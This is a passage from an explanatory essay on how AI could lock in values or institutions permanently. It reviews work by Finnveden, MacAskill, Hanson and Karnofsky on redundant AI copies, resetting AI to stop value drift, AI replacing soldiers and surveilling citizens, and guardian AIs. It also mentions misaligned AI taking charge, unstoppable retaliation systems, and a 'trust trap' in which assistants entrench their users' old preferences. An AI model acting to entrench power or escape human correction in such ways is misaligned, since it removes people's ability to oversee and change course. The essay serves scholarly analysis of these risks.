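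As Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, the definition doesn't distinguish a society that rashly locked in its first idea from one that has thought for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but still could. For example, Norway will probably have public schools for a very long time, but Norwegians control whether it does. People could also lose control without lock-in, if AI took society in directions that nobody could predict. Sienicki and Sienicki use a test closer to effective control. They call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it.

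### Keeping a goal exactly as it was

An institution that is meant to last needs a record of its purpose. Writing preserves people's words but not what they would have thought about new problems. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead. This could be a detailed software copy of a human brain, if scientists learn how to make one, or an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

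Computers can then preserve this mind by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between one check and the next. If one copy differs from the other two, the system replaces it. The system fails only if at least two copies become corrupted before the same check, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Over a hundred checks, the set of three would have about a 3% chance of failing, compared with a 63% chance of corruption for a single copy.

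More copies make failure much less likely. With nine, at least five would have to go wrong at once, and the chance of this at each check is about one in 80 million. With one check a year, the system would have about a 1% chance of failing within a million years.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, meaning that corruption in one copy doesn't make corruption in another more likely. That is reasonable for a faulty memory chip, but not for a meteor that hits the building where all the copies are. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies around the world. Distance doesn't protect against a bad software update that reaches every copy, or a flaw that was there when the first copy was made. If such an event has a 0.1% chance of happening between checks, the system is more likely than not to fail within 700 checks, however many copies it has.

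### Acting on the goal without drifting

An AI that runs a country also has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change its values. People's values seem hard to separate from their habits and experience, and an AI's might be too. Comparing copies of the AI wouldn't fix this, because the change would come from processing information correctly.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards. In a hard case, the institution could start a fresh copy of its original AI and tell it only what it needs to judge the case. It could also start several copies and tell them the facts in different orders. If their verdicts differed, something other than the original goal would be affecting them. The institution could often reset systems that did routine work to a tested state, and it could have less-informed copies supervise any systems that had to learn a great deal.

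If an idea kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from thinking about it. At the extreme, it could halt all philosophy and technological progress. This is one reason the paper gives for being especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted stagnation.

The founders would still have to align the AI. The authors think this would be easier than the usual alignment problem, because AI at about human level would be enough and an institution with no serious rivals could use slow, expensive methods. They are less certain about alignment and preventing drift than about storing the goal or defending the institution. But if alignment fails, they think misaligned AI is more likely to end up in charge than people are, so their doubt about alignment is little comfort to anyone who wants people to stay in control.

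### What ended past orders

Even an institution with a fixed goal could lose power. Governments have fallen or changed for many reasons, and AI might remove most of them:

| Source of change | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A new Soviet leader could bring in new policies | AI doesn't age, and better medicine might stop people from ageing |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI replaces soldiers and officials, and watches everyone else |
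| Foreign intervention | Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered the Aztecs | One power or a world government becomes too strong for anyone to attack |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The rulers get new inventions first and ban dangerous ones, until there is little left to invent |
| Shifting values | Each generation grows up with somewhat different views | Rulers choose the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the people, that come next |

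Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so using AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might turn against them would probably extend their rule more. Kulveit and colleagues also think that a state without human soldiers and officials would be less vulnerable to its people, but they don't argue that it would last forever.

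Watching everyone would be expensive at first. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a rough estimate of what a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. Running one AI watcher per person around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year per person, far more than the average person worldwide earns. But if the price of computing fell tenfold every ten years, which is within the historical range, the cost would be under $900 after twenty years. The paper argues that a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space.

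Natural disasters could also bring down the institution. Ord puts the risk that one will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed the same, such a disaster would be more likely than not within a million years. AI should be hardier than people, though, because it doesn't eat and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun.

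### MacAskill's estimate

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a world-dominating power that wants to preserve its constitution indefinitely. It trains an AI to enforce the constitution, makes all military and police AI obey it, and stores copies of the AI in many places. It periodically reloads the original AI to check that the working systems still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of the men behind the US Constitution, and asking them what the document means.

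Such an arrangement might not need a single ruler of the world. Two countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them, as long as each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. MacAskill also describes ways for values to last without a constitution:

- Powerful people might live indefinitely. If Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer, he could have filled the army and the Politburo with copies of himself.
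- People will probably be able to choose what new AI systems want, and perhaps what their own children want. A dictator might then have no need to watch his citizens, because he could create citizens who approved of him.
- People may learn to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, and others might do something similar under social pressure.
- Defence might become much easier than attack, particularly between distant star systems. Whoever settled a system first could then keep it.

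A government could start to entrench itself without all of this technology, well before anyone knew how to make its rule permanent. MacAskill imagines a world government that can keep itself in power for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether repeated extensions could keep a government in power depends on the risk of failure at each one, as in Krueger's example of ten successive AI systems. Ten extensions would take the government past 10,000 years, but if each carried a 10% risk of failure, it would probably lose power before then. MacAskill gives reasons to think the risk would fall over time, such as better forecasting and fewer surprises from new technology, but the early extensions would happen when technology was changing fastest.

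He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500. If events then make one of these outcomes 79% likely, the variance falls by about a third, to about 1,660. His estimate therefore leaves a great deal undecided. The fall could also come from good developments, such as lasting protection for human rights.

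The estimate is his own judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. It relies heavily on AI speeding up science and industry very soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a chance of over one in three that AI will start to accelerate its own development explosively within ten years.

### Would anything really last that long?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI could make an arrangement permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots".

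Companies and nations are weak evidence about an institution run by an AI that can reset itself, because the people who run them come and go. The point about software is harder to answer. Old programs often stop working even when every bit is intact, because the computers and programs around them have changed. An AI could likewise preserve a constitution perfectly and still govern badly under it, because the world it was written for no longer existed. The AI would then have to reinterpret the text, ban further change or accept the failures.

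Madison and Hamilton show how hard reinterpretation can be. They wrote most of *The Federalist*, the best-known defence of the Constitution, but in 1791 Madison argued that the Constitution didn't allow Congress to create a national bank, and Hamilton disagreed. As president in 1816, Madison signed a law creating a second national bank because he believed years of practice had settled the question. An institution that consulted AI copies of both men would have needed a rule for choosing between them, and one that consulted only Madison could have got a different answer depending on when it had copied him.

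Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a central body could settle such disputes and everyone else could follow its decisions. That would keep the dispute from splitting the institution, but it would give that body much of the power. Disagreement would not necessarily prevent lock-in either. If every interpreter favoured some version of the same constitution, the future would still be much less open than before.

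Hanson's other main objection is that societies compete. He raised it in 2021 in response to Holden Karnofsky's claim that AI could lead to societies that stayed stable for billions of years. Karnofsky agrees in his reply, *Weak point in “most important century”*, that better technology seems less likely to end competition than to end ageing or disorder. A government with complete control at home could still face an attack from outside.

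But Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end. A country that developed advanced AI a few months before the others could gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress and overpower them. The great powers could make an enforceable agreement to divide up territory. Or settlements in space could be so easy to defend that nobody would attack them. He says he is far from confident in any of this.

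AI could also make threats permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes how a country might irrevocably commit itself to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt it too. Rivals with such commitments might never fight, and the balance between them could last indefinitely. But if one country's AI mistook an accident for an attack, nobody could stop it from retaliating.

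Continued competition might not leave people in control either. Karnofsky points out that the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings might take over most of the galaxy by outcompeting all others. That outcome would be fairly predictable, so it could count as lock-in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, even if nobody chose it.

Hanson's objections are strongest against the claim that a single order could last forever. They are weaker against the claim that one could last 500 years, which would be permanent for everyone now alive and for many generations after them. The second claim is also easier to defend, because it requires only AI that reliably does the work of soldiers and officials and a ruler or group of rulers strong enough to deter attack, rather than perfect copying or the end of all competition.

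### Making human control permanent

People could use the same tools to protect their own control. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve goals such as having future societies make their decisions democratically. They suggest it might be good for an institution to resist all change except change that comes through a few processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, AI strong enough to prevent any coup could still obey election results.

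In the city that stopped writing its budget, the charter could require the city to employ two analysts who can write one without AI. A guardian AI would stop any council from cutting their jobs to save money. This would protect future residents from a loss they might not notice until it was too late. It would also stop a council in 2090 from replacing the analysts with something better, unless the charter included a way to change the rule.

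People may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, a problem MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox". Hanson thinks this is dangerous because a central power that could stop everyone else from locking in the world's values could also lock them in itself. He suspects that many people want such a power because they are sure their own values are best.

People today might be wrong about some of their values, as the many people who supported slavery in 1750 were. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, warns that locking in today's values could preserve their flaws and limit moral progress. Sahoo expects values built into AI systems in 2026 to outlast the moral understanding behind them.

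Germany's 1949 constitution raises a milder version of the problem. It forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but it also says that it will cease to apply if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. An AI that enforced the ban on amendments might also prevent them from adopting a new constitution.

An alternative is to make commitments that expire. Thomas Jefferson suggested to Madison in 1789 that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. The last essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which includes MacAskill's paper, proposes "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open. MacAskill's idea of escape velocity shows how this could go wrong, since whoever holds power for 20 years may use it to get another 40. A temporary guardian would have to be unable to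 extend its own term, and someone else would need enough power to remove it when the term ended.

It is hard to set the rule for removing the guardian, even without a time limit. If voters can dismiss it by a simple majority, it can't stop a majority from giving up control in a moment of panic or enthusiasm. If they can't dismiss it at all, they have given the final say to an AI, much as they would under the Kemalist version of a handover. One compromise is to make removal slow. Sweden, for instance, changes its constitution by passing the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. Voters could dismiss a guardian in the same way, provided it would step down.

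MacAskill would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but he writes that if some values are going to be locked in anyway, they should be open-minded ones (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). That suggests making as little as possible permanent, perhaps only people's ability to change their minds. Even this binds later generations, because they could not give up that ability for good, but it removes that one option to preserve the rest. John Stuart Mill defended a similar limit in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that the law should not let a person sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to end it.

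A guardian could more easily protect people's right to change course than their ability to use that right. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" that appeared in a computer model of people and their AI assistants. When an assistant closely matches its user's preferences, she trusts it and uses it more, and its growing influence holds her to the preferences it learned earlier. The paper also points out that people need to be able to overrule an AI and to notice when they should. Voters caught in such a trap could have a protected right to dismiss the guardian but never see a reason to use it.
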